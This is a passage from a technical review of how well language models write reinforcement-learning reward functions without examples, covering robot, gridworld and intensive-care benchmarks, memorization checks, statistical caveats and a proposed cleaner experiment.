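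A weak prompt probably lowers scores on easy and hard tasks alike, so it would distort the overall level of the scores more than their trend with difficulty. The choice of which tasks to highlight is more likely to distort the trend. Yang and colleagues name the pot and kettle tasks as examples of failure, and readers who remember only those two will think the baseline did worse across all six tasks than it did.

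### Tasks sorted by how well people did

One result in *RF-Agent* seems to contradict the claim outright. The paper sorts its ten tasks with two simulated hands by how often the human-written reward succeeds. The "expert-easy" group includes tasks with small objects such as cubes and bottle caps, while the "expert-hard" group includes tasks with larger objects such as kettles and doors. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, wrote all the rewards, and each method could generate up to 512 per task.

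Two of the methods are Eureka and REvolve. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions and combines the better ones, and in this experiment its feedback came from the simulator instead of from people. On three of the expert-easy tasks (placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle cap and stacking blocks), both methods fell below half of the human success rate. Both did well on the expert-hard tasks. If language models simply struggled more as tasks became more complex, both methods should have done better on the expert-easy tasks than on the expert-hard ones.

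Both methods revise their rewards after training, so only some of these results are evidence about zero-shot writing. The failures on the three easy tasks are, because a search that ends below half of the human rate must have started with first drafts that were about as bad or worse, apart from luck in the trial runs. The successes on the hard tasks don't show that zero-shot writing works there, since revision may have produced them. Yang and colleagues' baseline failed on the kettle, even though that task is from the group where the searches did well.

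Sorting tasks by the success of the hand-written reward also creates part of the pattern. Suppose a person and a model are equally good at writing rewards, and on any task each independently has an even chance of producing a reward that succeeds 80% of the time or one that succeeds 20% of the time. The model then averages 50% both on tasks where the person scores 80% and on tasks where the person scores 20%. It would seem to do worse than the person on easy tasks and better on hard ones, even though the tasks are equally difficult. The same effect probably influences the MiniGrid table above, which is also sorted by hand-written success.

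Sorting the tasks by number of stages would avoid this problem and give the claim more support. Placing an object in a bucket requires the hands to grasp it, carry it and let go. Stacking blocks requires much the same with more precision, while some of the door tasks in this collection need only a push. GPT-4's first drafts also failed on stacking in Xie and colleagues' experiments. So perhaps language models have trouble writing rewards for several stages in sequence, and the human success rate is just a bad measure of that kind of complexity.

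But this explanation comes after the fact and rests on a few tasks. The kettle task doesn't fit it well, because the hands have to manage a kettle and a bucket together, though the fitness function checks only where the spout is. The size of the model matters too. With GPT-4, Ma and colleagues' Eureka matched or beat the human reward on 15 of the 20 tasks in the same collection. *RF-Agent*'s own search, with the same small model and the same limit of 512, matched or slightly exceeded the human rewards on the expert-easy tasks, so GPT-4o-mini was evidently able to write good rewards for them, though it seldom did so on a first attempt.

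### Long tasks for a single arm

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* tests rewards on manipulation tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill, with five seeds each. On the two tasks it singles out as complex, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the baselines, which include Text2Reward, succeed less than 15% of the time, while its own method succeeds nearly 100% of the time.

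The Text2Reward baseline is not purely zero-shot, so these results support the claim about complexity less strongly than they appear to. For seven tasks, the experimenters reused reward functions that Xie and colleagues had published in 2023, choosing the few-shot version wherever there was one. This favors Text2Reward, but it means the results mix reward functions written with and without examples. The comparison also mixes language models, since the new method uses GPT-4o and the published functions came from an early version of GPT-4. The hole and peg tasks are not among the seven, so the experimenters generated new Text2Reward functions for them. A trend from the easier tasks to these two could therefore partly reflect a change in how the baseline rewards were made.

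The comparison with humans is also uncertain. The paper's baselines include the expert-written reward that comes with each environment. If that reward also stayed below 15% on the hole and the peg, then people and language models both failed on these tasks, as they did on BlockedUnlockPickup. Unlike with BlockedUnlockPickup, however, somebody found a reward that works for these tasks.

A language model also wrote that reward without seeing any results from training. In a single interaction, GPT-4o divides the task into subtasks and writes a function that measures progress through them. The system then rewards the agent for increases in progress, using the potential-based formula, and adds a bonus for success. The agent also receives a description of its current subtask, which the Text2Reward agents don't get, so the reward may not explain all of the method's advantage. In tests on Meta-World,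 however, the method still beat Text2Reward after the researchers removed the description. A model can apparently write a usable reward for a long task in one attempt if it is asked for a measure of progress, so the length of the task alone probably doesn't explain the earlier failures.

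## Tests on tasks unlike the public benchmarks

Isaac Gym, Bi-DexHands and Meta-World are public, and so are their human-written reward functions. A language model that writes a good reward for the Ant running task may therefore be recalling an existing one instead of devising its own. If so, its scores on familiar tasks are a poor guide to its performance on a newly invented task.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether language models copy existing reward code. GPT-4's Push Chair code closely resembled an expert reward that was not in its prompt, but most of the Eureka rewards that outperformed human-written ones were too different from them to be copies.

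### What recall predicts

Besides recalling a published reward or inventing a new one, a model can follow a common pattern. Rewards for robots tend to look alike. They increase as the robot gets closer to a target, add a bonus for success and subtract a penalty for violent movements. A model that has learned this pattern can apply it to a task that nobody has published, much as an experienced programmer would. The table shows how reward quality should change in each of these three cases, compared with a human-written reward for the same task.

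| Change to a known task | Model recalls a reward | Model applies the usual pattern | Model works the reward out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal that suits the usual pattern | Falls | Holds up | Holds up |
| New rule that breaks the usual pattern | Falls | Falls | Holds up |
| Renamed variables, all explained | Falls | Mostly holds up | Holds up |
| Renamed variables, not explained | Falls | Falls | Falls |

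A new goal is the easiest change to make, but unlike a changed rule, it can't separate a model that applies a pattern from one that reasons about the task. *From Laws to Motivation* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example from Crafter, a game that resembles Minecraft. In Minecraft a wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks. In Crafter it takes one piece of wood, and the player has to stand next to a table. A model that relied on Minecraft's recipe would write a reward for collecting the wrong materials.

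Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model extract the rules from recordings of human players and then write reward code from those rules. They did not test reward code written without the rules, so their experiment does not show whether the model would have fallen back on Minecraft's recipe.

### Two new tasks for the Ant

*RF-Agent* tests for recall with two invented Ant tasks. In Lie Down, the robot has to lie on its back. In Patrol and Return, it has to run to a checkpoint and back, finishing within 0.5 of its starting point.

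GPT-4o-mini wrote all the rewards, and each method could try up to 80 of them per task. The scores are success rates, shown with their spread over repeated training runs.

| Task | Sparse | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie Down | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.08 | 0.59 ± 0.11 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| Patrol and Return | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |

The paper concludes that reward writing by language models generalizes to novel tasks. The Lie Down task does at least rule out the simplest form of recall, which is copying the reward from the ordinary Ant task. That reward is for running forward as fast as possible, so an agent trained on it would run instead of lying down. All three methods must therefore have produced a different reward.

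A reward for Lie Down may not have been hard to find. The prompt for the ordinary Ant task includes environment code that calculates `up_proj`, a measure of how upright the robot's body is. If the prompt for Lie Down included the same lines, a decent reward would need little more than the negative of `up_proj`. Xie and colleagues had also published a reward for the same behavior earlier.

Patrol and Return is a better test of whether the model can depart from the usual pattern, because the target changes halfway. An Ant between the start and the checkpoint could be on its way out or back, and its position alone doesn't show which. The success test uses a variable called `task_phase`, which apparently records this. The task was much easier if the reward code could read that variable too, because the model then only had to write two distance terms and choose between them.

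The larger problem is that all three methods search through multiple drafts. Even if only 3% of GPT-4o-mini's drafts for a new task worked, 80 independent drafts would include at least one that worked 91% of the time, before any revision. The scores therefore don't show whether first drafts nearly always fail or are mostly fine.

The researchers also included no human-written reward for comparison, saying that a handcrafted expert baseline isn't feasible for such novel tasks. This is hard to accept, because they had already written the success tests, and a reward for running to one point and then another is not obviously harder to write.

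Without a human score for the new tasks, we can't tell whether the model writes worse rewards for them. On the ordinary Ant task, Eureka with GPT-4o-mini closes 72% of the gap between the sparse and the human reward. The 64% success rate on Lie Down can't be compared with that figure, because it measures something different.

The same experiment would provide much of the evidence needed to settle this, because Eureka's first sixteen reward functions for each task are zero-shot drafts. Comparing their average success on the two new tasks with that of a human-written reward would be much more informative than the best result of the whole search.

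### Indirect evidence from renamed code

The following two studies, by other researchers, examine what happens when familiar names are removed from code and equations. Neither involves reward functions, so both are indirect evidence.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) renamed the variables, methods and classes in Python programs without changing what the programs do. They first asked language models to summarize the code. GPT-4o recognized a Minesweeper program with its original names, but when the names were meaningless, it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game.

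Across a collection of such programs, GPT-4o's score for summarizing classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. DeepSeek V3's score fell least, from 87.7 to 76.7. Scores hardly changed on solutions to programming competitions, where variables usually have one- or two-letter names anyway.

Names contain information about what a program is for, so a large drop in summarizing is not a sign of recall. A person would also struggle to recognize Minesweeper without the names. The result is still relevant to reward writing, because a model has to understand an environment's code to write a reward for it, and the code of robot simulators uses long, descriptive names like those in the first collection. It suggests that renaming variables without explaining them would hurt reward writing a lot, which all three accounts in the table predict.

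Predicting a program's output is a more revealing test because the answer depends only on what the code does, so the names should make no difference. Le and colleagues tried four kinds of renaming on four models. The figures below are averages of the four models' success rates on a single attempt.

| Names in the code | Descriptive programs | Competition programs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
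| Placeholders such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Terms from an unrelated field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | 81.1% | 87.2% |
| Strings that look almost identical | 75.8% | 76.3% |

Every kind of renaming lowers the average score. Le and colleagues suggest that familiar names help models recall memorized answers. If that were the full explanation, misleading names should lower scores as much as meaningless strings do. But on the competition programs, misleading names lower scores by about 3 points, while near-identical strings lower them by 14. Much of the larger drop probably comes from the difficulty of telling the variables apart.

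In a test that better isolates memory, they also gave the programs new inputs, chosen so that the correct output would change, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On the competition programs, GPT-4o did this for 13 samples with the original names but only 2 with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick went from 9 to 3, and DeepSeek V3 never did it. Familiar names seem to make this error more likely in some models.

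In *LLM-ACES*, Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a different kind of problem. They asked Qwen3-32B to find the equations behind sets of measurements, such as the changing quantities in a physical or biological system. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposed equations and received the error of its best one so far. It recovered 17 of 63 systems exactly with the original variable names, and 2 when the researchers replaced those names with generic labels such as x₀ and x₁.

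The anonymous version was harder, but the paper's full method still solved much of it. In that method, the language model only suggests which mathematical operations to use, and a separate program fits the equations and requests more data. With the same model and anonymous names, the method found the correct form for 69% of the equations' components. The model alone had done badly even with 100 rounds of feedback, which suggests that feedback doesn't automatically make up for missing names.

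Abhyankar and colleagues interpret the drop from 17 to 2 as evidence of memorization, but some of it may reflect lost information instead. Someone who knows that two quantities are predator and prey populations has good reason to try a term that multiplies them, even without remembering the textbook equation.

The effect on reward writing would probably be smaller. A physical system has one correct equation, so recalling it helps a lot if it is famous, but a task can have many good rewards, and a model that can't recall the published one may easily write another. Both studies still suggest that performance on well-known problems can depend a good deal on their names, so researchers have reason to run the same check on reward code.

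### When a model's knowledge runs out

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of getting rewards from a language model. It uses tasks on web pages, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World.

Their most successful method used the model as a judge. It compared two moments from the game and chose the one that showed more progress. The researchers then trained a separate reward function r to agree with these choices, using the formula

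P(a preferred to b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾).

If a scores one point more than b, for example, the formula gives a 73% chance that the model prefers a. This was the only method that worked in all four settings, mostly without any training on the tasks. In ordinary Wordle, the resulting reward correlated almost perfectly with the value of each position under near-optimal play.

The same model's feedback correlated very poorly with the value of a position in Eldrow, a new game made by changing the meaning of Wordle's colored hints. This rule change should expose recall, since only the color code differs and the words and the goal stay the same. But the result is strong evidence of recall only if the model had been told the new code, because a person who didn't know about the change would misread the hints too.

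Klissarov and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how well the model could predict the text of the rules. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely options. The rules of Eldrow had a perplexity of 6.97, higher than that of the rules of Wordle. Perplexity gives researchers a way to estimate familiarity without access to the training data, but the estimate is rough because clumsy wording also raises perplexity.

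The judge also failed on one Meta-World task, sweep-into, where agents trained on its rewards succeeded only 15% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 100 captioned images of the task, which was enough for a large improvement. The captions described the scene and did not explain what to reward, so the model seems to have failed because it couldn't interpret the pictures.

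That failure is weak evidence about reward code, which normally reads positions and speeds directly rather than interpreting pictures. Eldrow is more relevant. A model that misremembers a rule while judging may still get some cases right, but if it writes the wrong rule into a reward function, the function will apply that rule at every step.

The study also tested rewards written as code, which did worse. When GPT-4o wrote rewards that had to work from camera images, agents succeeded 0% of the time without an expert demonstration in the prompt and 79% of the time with one. When the rewards could use the robot's measurements directly, the success rate with the smaller Llama 3 70B rose from 0% to 10% after the researchers added background knowledge about the environment.

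Missing information about the environment is a likelier explanation for those zeros than an unfamiliar task. Cameras appear only in the Meta-World part of the study, and Meta-World has been public since 2019. In earlier tests by Xie and colleagues, where the prompt described the environment much more fully, GPT-4's zero-shot rewards matched or beat the experts' on at least six of the ten Meta-World tasks.

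### Reward code for intensive care

*medR* moves away from games and robots altogether. Its researchers had language models write rewards for three treatment decisions in intensive care:

- For sepsis, the agent chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, with 25 possible combinations. The data cover 7,501 patients.
- For mechanical ventilation, the agent chooses among 18 combinations of ventilator settings, using data on 2,168 patients.
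- For dialysis, the agent sets a continuous flow rate, using data on 857 patients.

In the CodeGen condition, GPT-5 or Qwen3-Max wrote a Python reward function in a single pass, given only a description of the task and a list of the available measurements. This makes the test zero-shot, and it uses newer models than most of the robot studies. It also includes three human-designed rewards for comparison: one based only on survival, one based on hourly changes in the patient's condition, and one that combines the two.

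The table gives the estimated value of the policy trained on each reward. Higher is better, so −12 beats −40.

| Source of the policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded decisions | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Human reward, survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Human reward, hourly changes | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Human reward, combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
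| CodeGen with GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| CodeGen with Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| medR's method with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The paper calls the results of direct code generation (CodeGen) consistently suboptimal. They are worse than the results of medR's method, but medR has an advantage besides its special reward structure. It generates several candidates and selects one using fitness measures, whereas CodeGen generates code in a single pass.

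The zero-shot code fares much better against the human-designed rewards. On ventilation, GPT-5's reward has a higher average than all three human ones, and Qwen3-Max's is about level with the best human one. On sepsis, Qwen3-Max's reward falls between the two better human rewards, while GPT-5's is clearly worse than both. The dialysis scores are too uncertain to rank. GPT-5's 95% confidence interval runs from −53.4 to −26.4, which includes the average for every other reward in the table.

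### Why recorded data give weaker evidence

These scores are less trustworthy than success rates in a simulator, where researchers can watch a robot fail when it follows a bad reward. No one can give a past patient a different dose and see what happens, so medR uses the treatments doctors actually gave to estimate how well a new policy would have done.

It does this with weighted importance sampling. Each patient's record gets a weight

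w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ),

where π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment at hour t, and μ is the probability that the doctors would. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards, Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Records that look like the new policy's own decisions therefore count for more.

The weights can become so uneven that a handful of patients determine the result. A sepsis record covers up to 72 hours. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose the recorded treatment in ten of those hours, and equally likely in the rest, that patient counts 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much as one for whom the probabilities always match.

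The total rewards G come from DeepSeek-R1, another language model, which took no part in the training. The comparison therefore doesn't use any competitor's own reward, but G doesn't independently measure whether patients would get better. If language models share an error about good treatment, a reward containing that error could score well. The doctors' recorded decisions score worse than every trained policy in the table, by a wide margin on ventilation and dialysis, so either all these policies outperform intensive-care doctors or G is a seriously flawed measure.

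medR also measures how often each policy agrees with the doctors' choices for patients who survived. On sepsis, every reward in the study leads to agreement between 24.8% and 27.7%, and GPT-5's code is at 27.6%. This measure barely separates the rewards, and it would count against a policy that improved on the doctors.

The training method can also hide bad rewards. For sepsis and ventilation, medR uses batch-constrained Q-learning, which keeps the agent close to treatments that appear in the data. This precaution is sensible with patients, but it also stops the agent from exploiting loopholes that an agent in a simulator would find, so a flawed reward may look safer than it is.

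Even with a perfect evaluation, medR would not test reward writing on unfamiliar tasks. Intensive care is specialized, but medical textbooks and papers describe it at length, and medR takes several of its human-designed rewards from published research. GPT-5's training data may well contain more text about sepsis than about a robot Ant that patrols and returns.

Dialysis is perhaps the least familiar of the three tasks as a reward-writing problem, since the researchers found no earlier work that used a survival reward for it. Both CodeGen rewards have lower averages on dialysis than all three human rewards, as the familiarity claim predicts, but the differences are far too small for the data to support a conclusion. The clearest shortfall is GPT-5's on sepsis, which would be surprising if familiarity were the main influence, because the researchers could take all three kinds of human reward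 for that task from earlier work.

### A cleaner test

None of these experiments cleanly tests zero-shot rewards on unfamiliar tasks. *RF-Agent* uses new tasks but reports only rewards found through search. The drafts in medR are unaided, but they cover a well-documented field. The evidence on renaming comes from other kinds of problem. These experiments therefore don't measure whether zero-shot rewards get worse as tasks become less familiar, although there are good reasons to suspect that they do.

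Researchers could run a suitable experiment at modest expense by making two versions of DoorKey, each with an extra stage. In the conventional version, the agent picks up the key, steps on a marked square and then opens the door with the key. In the unusual version, the door opens only when the agent drops the key on the marked square, and carrying the key through the doorway ends the episode in failure. If the language model recalled a reward function for the original DoorKey, that function would reward the agent for picking up the key and using it on the door, but not for putting it down.

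People would first write a reward for each version, to confirm that agents can learn both within the same training time. If the human-written rewards worked on only one version, the researchers would have to adjust the grid until the two were about equally hard. They would also record each person's first attempt, to compare it fairly with the model's unaided drafts.

For each version, the model would then write one reward with the original variable names and one with neutral names that the prompt explains in full. Each prompt would state all the rules, and each reward would be a single zero-shot draft, repaired only if the code didn't run.

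Comparing the two versions reliably takes many drafts. Suppose that 60% of drafts work on the conventional version and 40% on the unusual one. With ten drafts for each, the standard error of the difference would be about 22 percentage points, larger than the 20-point difference. The researchers would need about 95 drafts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing both versions with two sets of names would take 380 drafts, slightly fewer than the 400 reward functions that Eureka can write for a single task.

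Researchers would have to repeat this test with several base tasks, because one odd rule might cause trouble for reasons unrelated to familiarity. They would also have to keep the new tasks private until the test was over. For models that reveal token probabilities, they could compare the perplexity of the two sets of rules to check that the unusual version was less expected.

Reading the drafts would help explain any difference. If the failed rewards for the unusual version still rewarded the agent for carrying the key to the door, the model would have been following the old task despite the new instructions. If they rewarded dropping the key but made the bonus too large or repeated it at every step, the model would have accounted for the new rule but made an ordinary shaping mistake.

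## How much depends on the prompt, the model and chance

A zero-shot reward may fail because the prompt lacked detail, the model was weak or a single draft was unlucky, rather than because of a limit of zero-shot writing itself. All three could explain the MiniGrid failures, because a small model wrote those rewards from a basic prompt, with only ten drafts per task. Wang and colleagues retested two of the tasks, DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, with a fuller prompt and two stronger models.

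The fuller prompt describes the whole interface and warns against common faults. Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each wrote ten first drafts per task from this prompt. The last two are 2026 models.

The researchers trained an agent on each first draft. They then let the model revise the draft up to three times, based on short training runs, and trained a new agent on the result with the same random seed. The table gives the average success rates and the change in percentage points, with a 95% interval for the change.

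| Model | Task | First draft | Refined | Change | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
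| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

### The fuller prompt

With the basic prompt, Haiku's first drafts reached 58.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 31.2% on KeyCorridor. With the fuller prompt, both scores were 20.9 points higher, which on DoorKey halved the gap between Haiku's rewards and the hand-written one. But the standard errors of the two differences are about 20 and 18 points, so either gain could easily be due to chance. Even the average of the two gains has a standard error of about 14 points. The researchers don't report a test of one prompt against the other.

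All the functions passed the automatic interface checks, but some of Haiku's DoorKey drafts still failed. The average and spread of the ten scores are consistent with eight drafts scoring near 99% and two near zero. A complete description of the interface was apparently not enough to make every draft work.

The fuller prompt is still zero-shot, but its warnings were written after Haiku's rewards were known to fail, including on DoorKey-8×8, so it passes on some lessons from training. How much this matters depends on the warning. The advice to prefer one-time bonuses applies to almost any task that ends with success, and anyone can copy it into a prompt. The reminder that actions 0 and 1 are rotations is useful only in MiniGrid, and someone with a new environment would have to work out the equivalent.

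### Stronger models on the same two tasks

On DoorKey-8×8, Opus 5's scores are consistent with nine drafts near 100% and one near 11%, while none of DeepSeek V4 Pro's ten drafts failed. DeepSeek's unaided rewards were therefore nearly as good as the hand-written reward, which reached 100%. On KeyCorridor, the first drafts of all three models beat the hand-written reward, although that reward was weak and reached only 29.2%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that zero-shot rewards generally fail on tasks with several stages.

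These results don't show how reliable the stronger models are. A model whose drafts failed 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing ten good ones in a row. The ranking also changes with the task, since DeepSeek has the highest average on DoorKey and Opus on KeyCorridor. The largest difference between first drafts, Opus's 32-point lead over Haiku on KeyCorridor, is only about two standard errors. Opus ran at a high-effort setting and DeepSeek with its thinking mode on, so some of their advantage may come from longer reasoning.

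A stronger model didn't always follow instructions better. The validator rejected 29 of DeepSeek's attempts at revision and none of Haiku's or Opus's. In 14 of those cases it couldn't extract a function from the answer, and in 11 the code tried to import modules, which the prompt forbids. Such mistakes do little harm, because the validator catches them before any training.

The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues say they can't determine whether the models' training data included MiniGrid descriptions or code, so DeepSeek may have been trained on similar rewards. The study tested the stronger models on only two tasks, each with three subgoals by the researchers' count, so it doesn't show whether Opus or DeepSeek could write a working reward for BlockedUnlockPickup, where nothing in the study worked.

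### Why none of the gains is significant

Five of the six averages rose after refinement, but none of the changes is statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. Most of the first drafts already worked, so the test had little chance of detecting a gain, and its result is weak evidence against refinement.

The researchers used a sign-flip test. If refinement made no difference, each seed's change would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test tries every combination of plus and minus signs and calculates the share whose average change is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. Opus improved on KeyCorridor with four seeds and did not change with the other six. Four changes have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs, and only two, all plus and all minus, are as extreme as the result. The p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, the lowest that four changes can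 produce. Correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.75.

A single comparison would need a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, to be significant after the correction. That requires changes on at least eight seeds, since 2/2⁸ is 0.0078 and 2/2⁷ is 0.0156. Opus's first drafts left only four seeds to improve on KeyCorridor, so refinement could not have reached significance there even if it had improved all four.

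### Chance in the draft and chance in training

Two things vary when a researcher asks for a new reward and trains an agent on it: which reward the model writes, and how the training goes. Wang and colleagues separate them with the formula

Var[J] = Var_f[E(R | f)] + E_f[Var(R | f)].

J is the performance of the trained agent, f is the reward function that the model happened to write, and R is the result of a training run with f. The first term is the variance between reward functions, after averaging over training runs. The second is the variance between training runs with the same function.

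Suppose that agents succeed 60% of the time overall. At one extreme, 60% of reward functions always work and the rest never do, so the first term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second is zero. At the other, every function works in 60% of training runs, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.24. The total is the same, but someone with a failed agent should ask for another reward function in the first case and train again with the same one in the second.

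To estimate the shares, the researchers took five reward functions and five training seeds for each of four tasks and trained all 25 combinations. The variance due to the reward function is

(MS_reward − MS_error) / 5.

MS_reward is five times the variance of the five functions' average scores. MS_error measures the variation left over after accounting for each function's and each seed's average. The subtraction is necessary because the functions' averages would differ a little by chance even if the functions were equally good. The table gives each source's share of the variance, with 95% intervals.

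| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–85) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The remainder includes rewards that work with some seeds and not with others. With only five functions and five seeds, the intervals are very wide, and only DoorKey gives a clear result. On DoorKey, nearly all the variation comes from which reward the model wrote, so training again on a failed reward would seldom help, but another draft from the same prompt might well work. Haiku could evidently write a good DoorKey reward zero-shot, but not reliably.

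These shares measure what makes scores differ, not how good the rewards are. If every reward function were equally bad, the reward function's share would be zero, so Hopper's 7% doesn't show that the model wrote good rewards for it. The 96% for DoorKey also depends on the model and the prompt. The scores of DeepSeek's ten drafts from the fuller prompt have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so there is hardly any variation to explain.

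Chance can also affect averages over ten seeds. With the basic prompt, refined rewards for KeyCorridor averaged 86.7% in the main experiment. When the researchers repeated the procedure with its default settings in other tests, using three to five seeds each time, the averages were 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. Together these reruns average about 50%, so the original 86.7% was probably lucky.

### Average and best results over repeated searches

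Cardenoso and Caarls measured how much results still vary by chance after a search. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model writes eight candidate reward functions in each of five rounds, and the system picks a winner using its own measures of success. They ran the search ten times per task, mostly with gpt-4.1-nano, a small model. They then trained agents on each of the ten winners with four new seeds, and did the same for ten runs of Eureka.

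| Task and measure | Default reward | LEARN-Opt average | LEARN-Opt best | Eureka average | Eureka best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 4.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 5.90 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

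For both systems, the average is worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks, while the best of ten runs beats the default on four. Someone who saw only the best results would wrongly conclude that a single run usually beats the default. The best results are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose them using the same scores they report.

Cardenoso and Caarls take this as a sign that finding a good reward "in one-shot" is difficult. But each of their averages covers ten rewards already selected by a search through 40 candidates, so the averages are not zero-shot results. Single drafts would probably do worse, but the experiment doesn't measure them.

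Some of the shortfall comes from failing to choose the best of the candidate rewards the model wrote. When the researchers gave LEARN-Opt the human-written measure of success to select with, its average on the Ant task rose from 5.30 to 7.01, level with the default reward, and the standard deviation across runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. On the Humanoid task, the average rose only from 4.46 to 4.53, so better selection wasn't enough there.

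Changing the model made less difference than one might expect. The researchers tried six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, plus a mixture of two, and almost all averaged below the default reward. Only the mixture, in which gpt-4.1-nano still wrote the rewards and the larger gpt-4.1-mini designed the measures for judging them, beat the default on the Humanoid. That result was the best of ten runs, so it may have been luck. The researchers also didn't test the largest models of the time.

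Eureka almost completely failed on the cabinet-opening task, which Cardenoso and Caarls attribute to a mismatch between the task and the source code in its prompt. LEARN-Opt used a written description of the robot instead and did better, though still poorly on average. In *RF-Agent*'s tests with GPT-4o and an older simulator, Eureka's reward outperformed the human-written one on a similar cabinet task, so the failure doesn't seem to be a general weakness of the method.

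### Model size in other searches

In *RF-Agent*'s tests, Eureka's average score rose from 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini to 2.00 with GPT-4o. Most of the rise came from the cabinet task, but the published averages imply that the normalised score was higher with GPT-4o on every task.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Ant | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| ShadowHand | 1.26 | 1.44 |
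| Anymal | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| AllegroHand | 1.22 | 1.98 |
| FrankaCabinet | −0.43 | 6.86 |

The larger model helps a lot on the Humanoid but only a little on the ShadowHand, which has about twice as many state dimensions, so the benefit isn't greatest on the robots with the most dimensions. GPT-4o-mini can also write better Humanoid rewards than Eureka found with it. With 80 attempts each, Eureka reached only 3.29, while RF-Agent's search found a reward that reached 5.91, slightly above the human reward's 5.89. RF-Agent's result with GPT-4o-mini was about as good as Eureka's with the larger model.

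*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5, a stronger model than either, in both Eureka and a new system, RDA. In RDA, the model also watches videos of the trained agent before it revises the reward. On twelve tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, agents trained with Eureka's rewards succeeded 87% of the time and those trained with RDA's 90%, compared with 74% for the benchmark's human-written rewards. On four longer tasks for a simulated humanoid, such as pushing a package to a target, the success rate was 42% with RDA, slightly higher with Eureka, and 8% with the human-written rewards.

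The models' lead over the human rewards is larger on the humanoid tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if zero-shot reward writing failed on complex tasks. But the models' rewards came from searches through 20 candidates on the tabletop tasks and 40 on the humanoid ones, while the human rewards had no such search in this study. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about first drafts.

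Another of their experiments tests this more directly, by varying the number of candidates per round on two tasks, delivering the package and plugging a charger into a socket, with three seeds each. The average success rate was 20% with one candidate in each of five rounds, 51% with two and 100% with eight. GPT-5 usually failed on these tasks when it wrote one reward at a time, even though it could revise its work after seeing videos, and its first drafts were probably no better. This is the best evidence here that a strong model's single drafts are still unreliable on hard tasks, though six runs is a small sample.

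Lee and colleagues also print GPT-5's first draft of the reward for the charger task. It rewards the robot for bringing the charger closer to the socket only while the gripper holds it, whereas GPT-4's unaided rewards for lifting cubes did not make a later stage depend on an earlier one.

The draft could still cause reward flooding. Before the charger is in place, its reward terms add up to as much as 6.8 per step, and success adds 8. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, which GPT-5's prompt left out, a robot hovering just short of the socket could earn a discounted total of up to 136 (6.8/0.05). If success ended the episode, finishing would earn at most 14.8. The draft avoids this problem only if the episode continues after success, so that the robot keeps collecting the larger reward.

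### Failures from older models
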